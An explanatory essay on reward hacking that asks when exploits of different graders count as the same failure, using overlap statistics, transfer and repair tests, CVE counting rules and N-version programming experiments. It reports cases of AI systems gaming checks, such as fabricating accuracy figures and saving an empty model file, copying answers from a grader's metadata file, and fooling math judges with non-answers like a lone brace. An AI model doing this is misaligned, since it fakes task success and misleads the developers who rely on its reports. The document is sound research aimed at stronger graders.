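# Deciding when two reward exploits count as the same failure

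## What does it mean for two reward specifications to share an exploit?

A reward specification is whatever assigns the score that developers use to train or judge an AI system. In reinforcement learning, the system tries many courses of action, and a training algorithm makes the ones that score well more likely. The specification can be a formula, a suite of tests that a program must pass, a grading script, a rubric that a second model applies to an essay, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Each of these is a stand-in for the task, and a system can sometimes score well without doing the task itself.

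An exploit is an input, output or course of action that earns a high score without doing the intended work. Doing the work can earn the same score, so the score alone does not distinguish an exploit from honest success. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Thaman (2026) describes an example in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The task had five steps and ended with training and evaluating a machine-learning model. An automatic checker confirmed that a report file contained three accuracy figures and that a model file existed. In one run, the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three plausible figures and saved an empty model file. The submission passed the automatic checker, but a second check exposed it by recomputing the results on hidden data.

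If the second check had also passed it, the two would have shared an exploit. In a hypothetical example, two engineers independently write graders for the same programming task, which is to read a file of customer records and list the line numbers of the damaged ones. The first engineer's grader, A, compares the program's output with the right answers for twenty files. By oversight, none of the files contains a damaged record, so the right answer is always an empty list. The second engineer's grader, B, damages records at random, runs the program and confirms that every line it lists really is damaged, but doesn't check for damaged lines that the program missed. A program that prints nothing, whatever the file, passes both graders, because its output matches A's answers for all twenty files and contains no wrong entries for B to find.

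Carefully designed graders can avoid passing untouched code. *AfterVibe* (2026) gave each of its coding tasks two graders and ran both on the code before anyone had worked on the task. One grader, a list of verification conditions, rejected the untouched code on every task.

### Why people write several specifications

Any single grader probably has flaws that can be exploited, so developers add others in the hope that their flaws are different. They may average the scores, take a vote, or use the lowest score, so that a submission has to score well on every grader. They may also train on one specification and use another to check the results.

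*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of groups of five reward models by taking their average, median or minimum, which improved the results. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the output chosen by the best groups to the untuned system's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the average single model. But some exploits survived because all five models made the same mistake. After training against the helpfulness models, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the percentages are no guide to current ones, but combining scores cannot correct an error that every model in the group makes, whatever their size.

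Cross-checking is common in newer training pipelines. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model-based judge examined each submission that had passed the tests, and any it classified as a successful hack received no reward. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents write a second test suite from the problem statement and one reference solution, without seeing the official tests or the submissions being audited. Withholding information from the second grader is useful because most verifier models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) let more hacks through once they could see that the first evaluator had passed the submission.

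### Independence, and what an excess means

Two graders fail independently when a failure of one carries no information about the other. Take a set of worthless submissions, and let P(A fails) be the share of them that grader A wrongly accepts. Independence means

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Suppose that out of 1,000 worthless submissions, grader A accepts 100 and grader B accepts 200. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to accept 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 of them, which is the chance overlap. If both accept 80, the overlap is four times what we would expect by chance, and a worthless submission that A accepts has an 80% chance of being accepted by B too. Requiring both graders to accept a submission still helps, but B catches only a fifth of A's errors, instead of the four fifths we would expect if their errors were independent. If both accepted fewer than 20,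 the graders would complement each other.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in counts: if one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures under independence is F₁ × F₂ / T. Programs by twelve language models shared far more failures than that. Majority votes among three and five programs achieved only 0.43 and 0.44 of the reliability gain expected if failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reran Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 48 AI-written programs and found 429 coincident failures, where about 115 would be expected under independence. The programs in both studies computed answers rather than grading them, so although the same formula applies to graders, the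 size of the excess may not carry over.

An excess can arise because the graders' authors made the same mistake, or because some submissions are harder to grade than others, so that graders with unrelated weaknesses err on the same ones. Nogueira and colleagues analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to limit the second effect. Even a large excess does not establish a common defect, since the two graders in the customer-records case fail together although their authors made different mistakes.

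For graders that give scores instead of verdicts, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. Let J judges have errors of equal variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread) and average correlation ρ with one another. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0, five judges reduce the variance to 0.2 of its original size. With ρ = 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6, which is a smaller reduction than two independent judges would give, and adding more judges never brings it below 0.5.

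Errors that the judges share are a bigger problem in training than these averages suggest. Training generates many candidate submissions and favours the ones that score highest, instead of drawing submissions at random. This selection is an efficient way to find the shared errors, so a shared exploit that is rare in a random sample can still become the main thing a system learns.

### Faults and failures

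Software engineers have long separated the defect in a system from the wrong result it produces. The usual reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error that leads to the failure. It is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise. Under this taxonomy, a system can also fail while doing exactly what its written specification demands, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

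The service a grader provides is a verdict. Passing worthless work is a failure of that service, and the submission that caused the failure is the exploit. The loophole is the fault that made the failure possible. In the example, grader A has no damaged file, and grader B doesn't check for missed lines. An even closer term for a loophole is "vulnerability", which Avižienis and colleagues use for an internal fault that lets something outside the system do harm.

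A loophole can lie dormant in a grader for years without any submission exploiting it, so a list of observed exploits may leave out some loopholes. A loophole is also "adjudged or hypothesized" because it is someone's explanation of a failure. Anyone who knows that the work is worthless can observe that the grader passed it, but two competent people may disagree about why.

People can disagree about whether a loophole is in the reward signal or the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, but says the boundary is fuzzy because the two jointly specify the task. If two graders run in the same sandbox and the sandbox leaves the answers readable, the same loophole undermines both graders, even if they were written independently.

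### Who decides what the task was

Everything above assumes that somebody knows which submissions are worthless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build that assumption into a formal definition. They take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and a set of policies, a policy being a complete rule for how a system acts. J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average under R₁, and J₂(π) the same under R₂. The two functions are hackable, relative to that set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

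J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. The robot's reward and the owner's are therefore a hackable pair. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it still omits the kitchen, but it never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order to the owner's, so the pair is unhackable.

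The definition is symmetric and does not identify R₁ as a proxy and R₂ as what people really want, so whoever applies it must supply that judgement. A shared exploit therefore involves three reward functions, with both graders ranking π′ above π and the true reward ranking π above π′. Two graders that agree on every ranking are unhackable as a pair, yet they share every exploit they have. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for scores. Five judges that all overrate long answers by the same amount produce exactly the scores that five accurate judges would produce if long answers really were that much better. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption, because comparing the judges with one another cannot do it.

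Skalse and colleagues also show that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Practically every useful grader is hackable in this sense, so a yes-or-no test for hackability is of little use. It is more useful to ask which exploits exist and which of them recur across graders.

In practice, researchers substitute a stronger check for the true reward, and their choice of check affects the count. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records an exploit when the training verifier credits a rubric item that a panel of three judges rejects. If the panel wrongly credits the item too, the exploit goes unrecorded, even though a study of shared failure needs exactly these cases. Random noise in the check has the opposite effect, because it looks just like an error common to all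 the judges, as Afrin and Shihab show.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) is unusually strict about what it counts as a false positive. Some of its test runs claim success but write nothing, and it counts a false positive only when an independent check confirms that the outcome was wrong. It also gives one task's verifier a correct run of a different task. The study does not count an acceptance there as a false positive, even though it looks like one, because the evidence does not establish that the verifier's own task remained undone.

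Sometimes the intended task is itself unclear. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics task that gave full marks to a 134-line program with no grid, the structure on which a numerical solver works. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and fixed one diagnostic at zero. If the task was to write a solver, the program is a fraud. But the paper concludes that the task tested only whether an agent could deliver a program that works against a specified interface, and on that reading it is much harder to call the program fraudulent.

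### The same program, the same trick or the same defect

Even when these judgements are settled and two graders have each accepted worthless work, it is still undetermined whether they share an exploit. In the customer-records case, the same program gets past both graders by the same trick, reporting nothing. But the graders have different defects, so adding a damaged file to grader A's collection leaves grader B as vulnerable as before.

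Conversely, a count of shared programs can miss a shared exploit. Thaman records a run in which OpenAI's o3 found a metadata file belonging to the grader and copied the answers out of it. If two graders both left their answers readable, but in files with different names, a program that read one file would not pass the other grader, and the count of shared programs would be zero. The trick would still be the same in both cases, and so, on most descriptions, would the defect.

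Real graders show similar divergences. *AuraForge* (2026) sorted 179 wrong verdicts by human-written and machine-written security tests into categories and found that several categories had the same root cause: the test's author, whether a person or a model, had written it against a single implementation. The defect appeared in the assertions and inputs of the human-written suites, and in the mock, a dummy component that stands in for a real one, of the machine-written suites. In the rubric study, a weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many items as a strong one, but the proportions of the different kinds of mistake were nearly identical, so how similar the two verifiers look depends on whether one counts mistakes or compares their kinds.

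Exploits can be matched by program, trick or defect. The program is the grader's input, the trick is a behaviour that many programs can have in common, and the defect is the loophole. Nogueira and colleagues warn that distinct faults can produce identical behaviour and that similar faults can show up differently, so none of the three can safely stand in for another. A claim that two graders share 30% of their exploits is ambiguous unless the study states which of the three it counted.

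## Should exploits be matched by input, by behaviour or by loophole?

Matching exploits by input requires only the graders' verdicts. Matching by behaviour requires someone to describe what each exploit does, and matching by loophole requires someone to explain why the grader accepted it.

### Matching by input

A researcher assembles a pool of submissions, determines which are worthless, runs both graders on the whole pool and counts the worthless submissions that both accept. This doesn't require reading the graders' code.

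In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) built such a pool for language models that judge answers to mathematics problems. They chose 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:", and submitted each kind to seven judges for 471 problems. One judge accepted the brace on 84.7% of them, another on 63% and a third on 13%. A fourth, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 0.4% of the problems.

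Acceptance rates like these do not determine how often two judges fail on the same problem. The judges at 84.7% and 63% must both have accepted the brace on at least 47.7% of the problems, because their rates add up to 147.7%. The judges at 63% and 13%, however, may never have accepted it on the same problem. To count coincident failures, where both judges are wrong on the same problem, a researcher has to keep every judge's verdict on every problem.

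Error rates measured during training are no substitute for testing judges on the same responses. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained systems against two model-based judges and measured each judge's accuracy on the outputs of the system trained against it. The paper points out that these figures are therefore not a direct comparison of the judges.

A low overlap on a fixed pool also doesn't prove that two graders have different origins. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) built pairs of mathematical answers whose correct verdict was known by construction, then ran several automatic checkers on them. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs.

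Matching exploits by input avoids questions about intent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates deliberate hacks from unearned passes caused by a weak verifier. In one case, the rubric required tests in an existing file, but the agent wrote all seven tests in a new file and passed. The paper does not treat this as reward hacking, but a count of coincident failures can include it because the verifier accepted work that did not meet the requirements.

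### Matching by behaviour

To match exploits by behaviour, the researcher describes what each exploit does without mentioning either grader, then compares the descriptions or sorts them into categories. In the customer-records case, the description might be "reports no damaged lines, whatever the file contains". This method works even when the graders belong to different tasks and no submission could run on both.

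In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to cheat on command-line tasks that each came with their own tests, and collected 3,632 successful hacks across 331 tasks. The exploits were specific to each task, so the exact commands were of little use for comparison and more general descriptions were needed. The most common label, "hollow implementation", applied to 2,243 hacks and covers solutions that pass the tests without any real logic.

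With a label that broad, almost any two weak test suites will appear to share a behaviour. Even much narrower labels can hide large differences. In the 14 families Lyu and colleagues studied, a single string's acceptance rate could differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. Two judges could therefore both be vulnerable to a family even if no string in it fooled both.

Exploits can also carry several labels. Bercovich and colleagues' counts add up to 6,447 labels for the 3,632 hacks. Before comparing exploits, a researcher has to decide whether two of them match when they share one label or only when they share all of them.

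### Matching by loophole

To find a loophole, the researcher starts from the check that should have rejected the submission and records the gap between what the check did and what it would have had to do. Two exploits match if their gaps are the same.

In Thaman's model-training task, the checker confirmed that a model file existed but never opened it. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes an early prototype in which a language model wrote the rewards for computer-use tasks. One reward gave 0.3 points if a spreadsheet existed at the right path, even if the file was empty. An empty spreadsheet would not pass Thaman's checker, so the two exploits do not match by input. They do share a loophole, because both specifications, though written separately, check that a file exists but not what it contains.

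Failures on different inputs can share a cause within a single program too. Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied the inputs on which two nuclear-reactor shutdown programs failed. He argues that one defect can cause failures in several separate regions of the input space when earlier steps of the program turn very different inputs into the same faulty intermediate value. The argument should carry over to graders written as ordinary code, since they also process a submission in steps.

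A loophole is much harder to trace in a reward model, which has no faulty line of code to point to. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found a reward model that gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. That describes the model's behaviour, but the underlying defect might be a gap in the training data or a general preference for length, and we can't tell which from the high scores alone.

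Researchers can trace exploits to loopholes with certainty by planting the loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds known loopholes into each task, so software can detect the use of each one without a human or a model having to interpret the run. Because the designer chose the loopholes, such a benchmark can show which ones an agent finds, but not which mistakes independent task writers would make.

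### The transfer test

Comparing descriptions leaves a lot to opinion. The transfer test replaces some of that opinion with an experiment, by running an exploit found against one grader on another. For an exploit of grader A, the steps are:

1. Run the exploit on A again and confirm that it still earns reward, because a model-based judge may not give the same verdict twice.
2. Change only what grader B needs in order to read the submission, such as the output format, following rules fixed in advance.
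3. Run the submission on B.
4. If B accepts it, check by independent means that it is still worthless for B's task.
5. Repeat the procedure in the other direction, with exploits found against B.
6. Run ordinary worthless submissions on both graders, to learn how often each one accepts bad work that nobody designed as an exploit.

The rules in step 2 determine what the test matches. If they forbid all changes, the test matches inputs. If they let a program look for B's metadata file instead of A's, the test is closer to matching behaviours.

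Bukharin and colleagues tested whether attacks on one reward model also work on others. They trained a separate attacking model against each of three reward models, and human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks as successful. When they tried the attacks on the other reward models, they found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, which have 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

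This looks like good evidence that the reward models have different weaknesses, but the design of the search explains part of it. The attacker did not simply look for answers that its target overrated. For an answer y to a prompt x, it maximised

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is a second reward model's score and λ is a weight, typically greater than 1. The attacker therefore earned more for answers that the second model disliked. When the target was the Skywork model or the larger Nemotron model, the second model was the smaller Nemotron model, so training pushed the attacker away from exploits that would transfer to it. For attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, the researchers used an in-house reward model instead, which makes the lack of transfer to the larger one more informative. They acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models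 overrate, and those are the shared exploits.

An exploit can fail on a second grader that has the same loophole, because another of that grader's checks may block it. Suppose graders A and B both accept an empty model file, but B also rejects any run that finishes in less than a minute. A program that saves an empty file and exits immediately will pass A and fail B. The same program will pass both if it pauses for a minute before exiting. Bishop found this kind of masking in the reactor programs, where a correct warning signal could hide a faulty one because the program combined them. To look for masking, a researcher can switch off B's other checks one at a time and rerun the exploit each time.

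A successful transfer shows that two graders accept the same exploit but not why they accept it, as with the program that prints nothing in the customer-records case.

### The repair test

The repair test treats two exploits of one grader as the same if a single minimal correction removes both. For exploits x and y, the steps are:

1. Trace x to a defect and write the smallest correction that makes the grader reject x.
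2. Run the corrected grader on x and on a set of honest solutions. It should reject x and accept the honest solutions.
3. Run y on the corrected grader.
4. Restore the original grader and start again from y.

Developers already do the first half of this procedure when they repair graders. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, added a new check after each successful attack and tested the check against that attack and against reference solutions. Running the other known attacks on the corrected grader as well would be enough to make this a repair test.

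Steps 3 and 4 can give different answers. Suppose customer-records grader A has no test file with a damaged record. Program x prints nothing, and program y detects missing fields but overlooks invalid dates. If the engineer adds a file with a missing field, A rejects x but still accepts y. If the engineer adds a file with an invalid date, A rejects both. Someone who corrects x first, using the missing-field file, would count two loopholes, while someone who corrects y first would count one. It is best to record the two exploits as nested and state the order of the corrections.

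It is even harder to say what makes a correction minimal. Lyu and colleagues used rules that each blocked a single pattern, and when they blocked the one a system was exploiting, the system switched to another. If corrections must be that narrow, the judges' 14 weaknesses count as 14 loopholes. But all 14 kinds of answer lack the boxed final result that the problems require, so a single rule rejecting every unboxed answer would remove them all, and they would count as one loophole. That rule would also reject some correct answers. When the researchers compared a rule-based checker with a hand audit of 200 responses, all five disagreements were over correct answers without a box.

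A very broad patch can remove unrelated exploits. Moving grading to a separate machine and recomputing every result there stops both programs that read the answer file and programs that edit the grading script, though few people would call these the same mistake. One workable restriction is that each patch should enforce a single stated requirement of the task, such as "the model file must load". Under this rule, banning one particular string is too narrow and redesigning the whole grader is too broad.

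The test is even cruder for reward models, because retraining changes the whole model. Bukharin and colleagues repaired their reward model by adding about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data and training a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. But if two exploits disappear together after retraining, that is weak evidence that they had a common cause.

### The CVE counting rule

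Computer security uses a version of the repair test. The CVE Program assigns identification numbers to publicly known security flaws, and its analysts have to decide whether a report describes one flaw or several. They used to sort flaws by type. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written by the research institute HSSEDI for the US Department of Homeland Security, argued against this because "type" could mean a flaw's cause, its impact or the method of attack, and the security community had not agreed on which. It proposed asking whether each flaw was "independently fixable" and estimated that this would cut processing time by about 10%.

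The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, as they stood in 2018, count bugs separately if someone could write a fix for each one alone, whether or not the vendor does fix them separately. The current version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), keeps this criterion and has analysts assign one number if they are unsure. If one flaw occurs only when another does, as when a buffer overflow happens only after an integer overflow, the two count as one. Analysts must use their own judgement to interpret "independently fixable", so the criterion reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it.

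Counting works differently across products. Those that share the vulnerable code get one CVE number, and those that don't get separate numbers. Analysts who are unsure should also assign separate numbers. HSSEDI describes many products whose developers accidentally make the same mistake, and each codebase still gets its own number. That suits the CVE Program because each codebase needs its own patch.

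This part of the rule would not work for a study of independent graders, because two engineers who write separate code would always get separate numbers, even if they had made the same mistake. The measured overlap would be zero by definition. The rule can still be used to count loopholes within one grader. A researcher can use the repair test to list each grader's loopholes and then compare the two lists by the requirement that each correction enforces. Making the checker open the file would repair both Thaman's task and the *CUA-Gym* prototype, so the two lists would have that entry in common.

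Under another CVE provision, a flaw in a published standard gets a single number if the standard cannot be used securely, however many products follow it; otherwise, each vulnerable implementation gets its own number. This is a useful precedent for graders written from the same task description. By analogy, if the description leaves out a requirement and two engineers leave it out of their graders because they followed the description, the defect belongs to the description. Counting it as two independent mistakes would exaggerate how alike the engineers are.

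### Where the exploits come from

The choice of level also depends on how the researchers found the exploits. If they ran a fixed pool of submissions through both graders, they can match exploits by input, behaviour or loophole. If they attacked each grader separately, the two resulting lists of exploits will seldom share an identical program. Matching by input will then show almost no overlap, even for similar graders, unless someone tests each grader's exploits on the other.

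Attacking graders separately can also make the behaviours they reward seem to overlap less than they do. Bukharin and colleagues found that the Skywork model rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model rewarded gibberish inside long answers, and the larger one rewarded answers without punctuation. But two attacks on a single grader can differ just as much. Lyu and colleagues trained the same small model three times against the same judge, after teaching it to produce the 14 kinds of non-answer at different rates. The kind that the judge accepted most often was the first exploit in only one of the three runs.

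Which exploit appeared first depended on how often the starting model produced each kind of answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Once an exploit took over, it crowded out the rest, so each run with any exploitation showed only one or two. Suppose a grader has ten exploits that are equally easy to find, and each attack stops at the first one it finds. Two attacks on the same grader will then agree only one time in ten. A study that relies on separate attacks should therefore attack one grader twice, to measure the overlap to expect between identical graders.

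For the same reason, an exploit may exist even if an attack did not find it. One of the judges in the study accepted "Thought process:" on 37% of the problems, but training on hard problems led to exploitation in only one of three runs. Someone who saw only the other two runs would have listed no exploits for that judge.

A fixed pool has the opposite weakness. It contains only what its compilers thought of, and training may lead a system to outputs that nobody included. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, recommends measuring them on the system's own outputs as training proceeds. Researchers can do this and still use a common pool if they save outputs from both training runs at several stages, combine them and run both graders on the full set. This tests both graders on everything that either attack found, but it cannot detect exploits that both attacks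 missed.

### Which question each level answers

A developer who plans to let several graders vote wants to know how often most of them will accept the same worthless submission. Input matching measures this directly, provided the pool resembles the submissions the graders will receive. The result of the vote is the same whether or not the graders fail for the same reason.

Once a system trains against the combined score, one rare region of wrong scores is enough to make the score unusable, as *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out. A low overlap on a pool therefore gives little assurance that the score is safe to train against. Matching by behaviour is a better guide, because an optimiser is not tied to one exact program. If copying answers from a metadata file works on both graders, training can produce a program that looks for either file.

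Even so, two graders can have no behaviour in common and still be fooled by the same answer. For example, an answer that repeats the prompt and leaves out the punctuation combines a trick that worked on the Skywork model with one that worked on the larger Nemotron model, and it might get a high score from both. Nobody could predict this by comparing lists, but a search against the combined score can test it directly. Finding an answer that fools every grader would settle the question, while finding none would leave it open, because a longer or better search might still succeed.

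Matching by loophole tests whether engineers made the same mistake, so it is the level to use when deciding whether to recruit engineers with different backgrounds or give them different information about the task. In the customer-records case, counting shared inputs would wrongly suggest that the two engineers think alike.

### Borderline cases

Two graders can both overrate a worthless submission but give it different scores. Suppose grader A gives it 0.9, grader B gives it 0.6 and the pass mark is 0.7. The submission passes with 0.75 if the developer averages the scores, but fails if the developer takes the lower one. Whether this is a shared exploit depends on how the scores are combined, so it makes sense to record both and apply the rule the developer will use.

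When scores are continuous, someone also has to decide how high the score and how bad the work must be for a case to count. Bukharin and colleagues used two criteria. Under the standard one, an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored it above another answer that a more trusted model ranked higher. Under the strict one, the target had to score the attack above its average for ordinary answers, and the trusted model had to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the standard criterion and on none under the strict one. Their own method succeeded on 100% under either. Flagrant exploits will count under almost any threshold, but the number of mild ones depends heavily on where it is set. Because reward models use different scales, setting thresholds relative to each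 model's ordinary scores also makes more sense than using one raw number for all.

The definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues avoids thresholds, because it depends only on whether two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies it to training and shows that it differs from the share of exploits among accepted answers. Suppose a grader accepts 50 answers in 100 at the start of training, 45 correct and 5 worthless. Later it accepts 70, of which 50 are correct and 20 worthless. The worthless share of accepted answers has risen from 10% to 29%, but the number of correct answers has also risen, so the true reward and the grader's reward both rank the later system higher. By the ranking definition, no reward hacking has occurred. A study that counts individual exploits would find 15 more of them, and it still needs its threshold.

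Finally, one exploit may use two loopholes. The run that Thaman describes submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty model file, and the checker verified neither. Either recomputing the figures or loading the model would have been enough to stop it. These still count as two loopholes because each can be exploited without the other, by inventing figures for a real model or by reporting real figures and saving an empty file. In the CVE rules' pair of overflows, by contrast, one flaw does nothing without the other. The exploit would fail against a second grader that loaded the model but did not recompute the figures, even though that grader has one of the same two loopholes. Recording a list of loopholes for each exploit, instead of a single cause, preserves that partial match.

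## What did software experiments find when they matched failures in different ways?

In the 1980s, software engineers working on N-version programming argued over whether to match failures by shared input or by shared defect. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voter picks the majority answer. Voting helps most if the versions rarely fail together. This mattered in practice because the Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

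### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same requirements fail independently. They gave one requirements document to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each student wrote a Pascal program that reads simulated radar echoes, given as points in a plane, and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The program checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric. One condition is that some three points are too far apart to fit inside a circle of a given radius.

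Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a new set of tests for each program, because a common set might have filtered out faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

For each input, each program produced 241 yes-or-no results: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15 values and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 differed from the reference or if the program raised an error, such as taking the square root of a negative number. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different results wrong, even if both made the right launch decision.

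The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

### The z-statistic

To find out whether 1,255 was more than chance would produce, Knight and Leveson calculated how many such inputs to expect if the programs failed independently. Let p₁ be the share of inputs on which program 1 fails, p₂ the share for program 2, and so on up to p₂₇. The probability that no program fails on a given input is then

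P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

Each term in the brackets swaps one program's chance of success for its chance of failure. What remains is the probability that two or more fail:

P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁

With only two programs, P₂₊ comes to p₁ × p₂, the usual formula for chance overlap. If n is the number of inputs and K is the number on which two or more programs actually failed, the statistic is

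z = (K − nP₂₊) / √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊))

The numerator is the observed count minus the expected count. The denominator is the standard deviation of K under independence, which measures how much the count would typically vary between random sets of a million inputs. The expected count is about 127 and the standard deviation about 11, so the observed count of 1,255 is roughly 100 standard deviations above the expected count. Knight and Leveson give z as 100.51, and their threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33. The test treats K as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when failures are very rare, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that the gap is far too large for this to matter.

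A large z is strong evidence of some dependence, but it doesn't measure how much the programs' failures overlap. If the same programs ran on four million inputs and failed at the same rates, z would roughly double, while the ratio of observed to expected would stay at about 9.9.

z also does not separate shared mistakes from inputs that are hard for everybody, because the calculation assumes that a given program is equally likely to fail on every input. Knight and Leveson deliberately left the causes of failures out of the test.

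The total also doesn't show how unevenly the failures were distributed. Program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, written at the other university, failed on every one of them. Program 20 failed on 936 inputs in all, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. The 323 shared failures are 100% of program 8's failures but only 35% of program 20's, so the measured overlap depends heavily on which program's total is used as the denominator.

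### From failures to faults

Knight and Leveson then traced the failures to mistakes in the code and found 45 faults. They defined a fault as a piece of text in one particular program, so a mistake counted twice if two programmers made it, or if one programmer made it in two similar launch conditions. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

Four programmers made the same mistake, but it rarely caused their programs to fail on the same input. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function that everyone had to use checked only six significant digits, so some borderline cases came out wrong. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The four programs therefore share a failure if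 failures are matched by defect, but look nearly unrelated if they are matched by input. Eight is still well above chance, since independence would predict only about 0.25 coincident failures even if each program had failed 206 times.

Another mistake concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of them, the other two are either in the same direction, at an angle of zero, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of the code handled the points differently. All 37 were among the 231. Although both programmers overlooked the same possibility, when failures are matched by input, the two programs fail together in 16% of the cases where either fails.

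The number of faults in a program is also a poor predictor of how often it fails. Program 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, while program 22 had three faults and failed 9,656 times.

### The dispute over the unit

N-version programming was largely the idea of Algirdas Avižienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He and his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process, and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. After acceptance, testing uncovered five more, including one identical pair, and code inspection uncovered another six, all different.

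In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that this was the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, not source code, so the relevant question is whether the programs fail at the same time. The UCLA papers reported no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether the six programs failed independently.

The objection is sound, but the choice of unit can't explain the whole disagreement. Even counted by fault, about half of the faults in the 1986 programs were shared, compared with two of the 82 at UCLA. Timing probably explains part of the gap. All 45 faults in the 1986 experiment survived the acceptance test, while the UCLA teams removed their 82 before acceptance. Two of the 11 faults they found afterwards were identical, and both were among the five that testing uncovered. These numbers are very small, but they fit a suggestion in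 the 1986 paper that testing removes one-off slips more readily than shared misconceptions. Knight and Leveson add in their reply that people who write test data may have the same misconceptions as the programmers.

The UCLA method may also have kept the count of identical faults down through its tests, which checked the programs' results against one another. Such a comparison cannot detect a mistake that every program makes, and the six designs were very similar because the 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms.

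Better evidence came from a NASA project in which four universities wrote 20 programs from a single specification, using a method close to UCLA's. A group that included one of the critics ran them on 921,000 inputs. Like Knight and Leveson, the group rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, even though the development process was more careful.

### Do the wrong answers have to agree?

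Another critic, Mark Joseph, agreed that failures should be counted but wanted to count fewer of them. He argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs produce similar errors. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and gives no answer. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no answer is also a failure, because otherwise a program that crashed every time would count as perfectly reliable.

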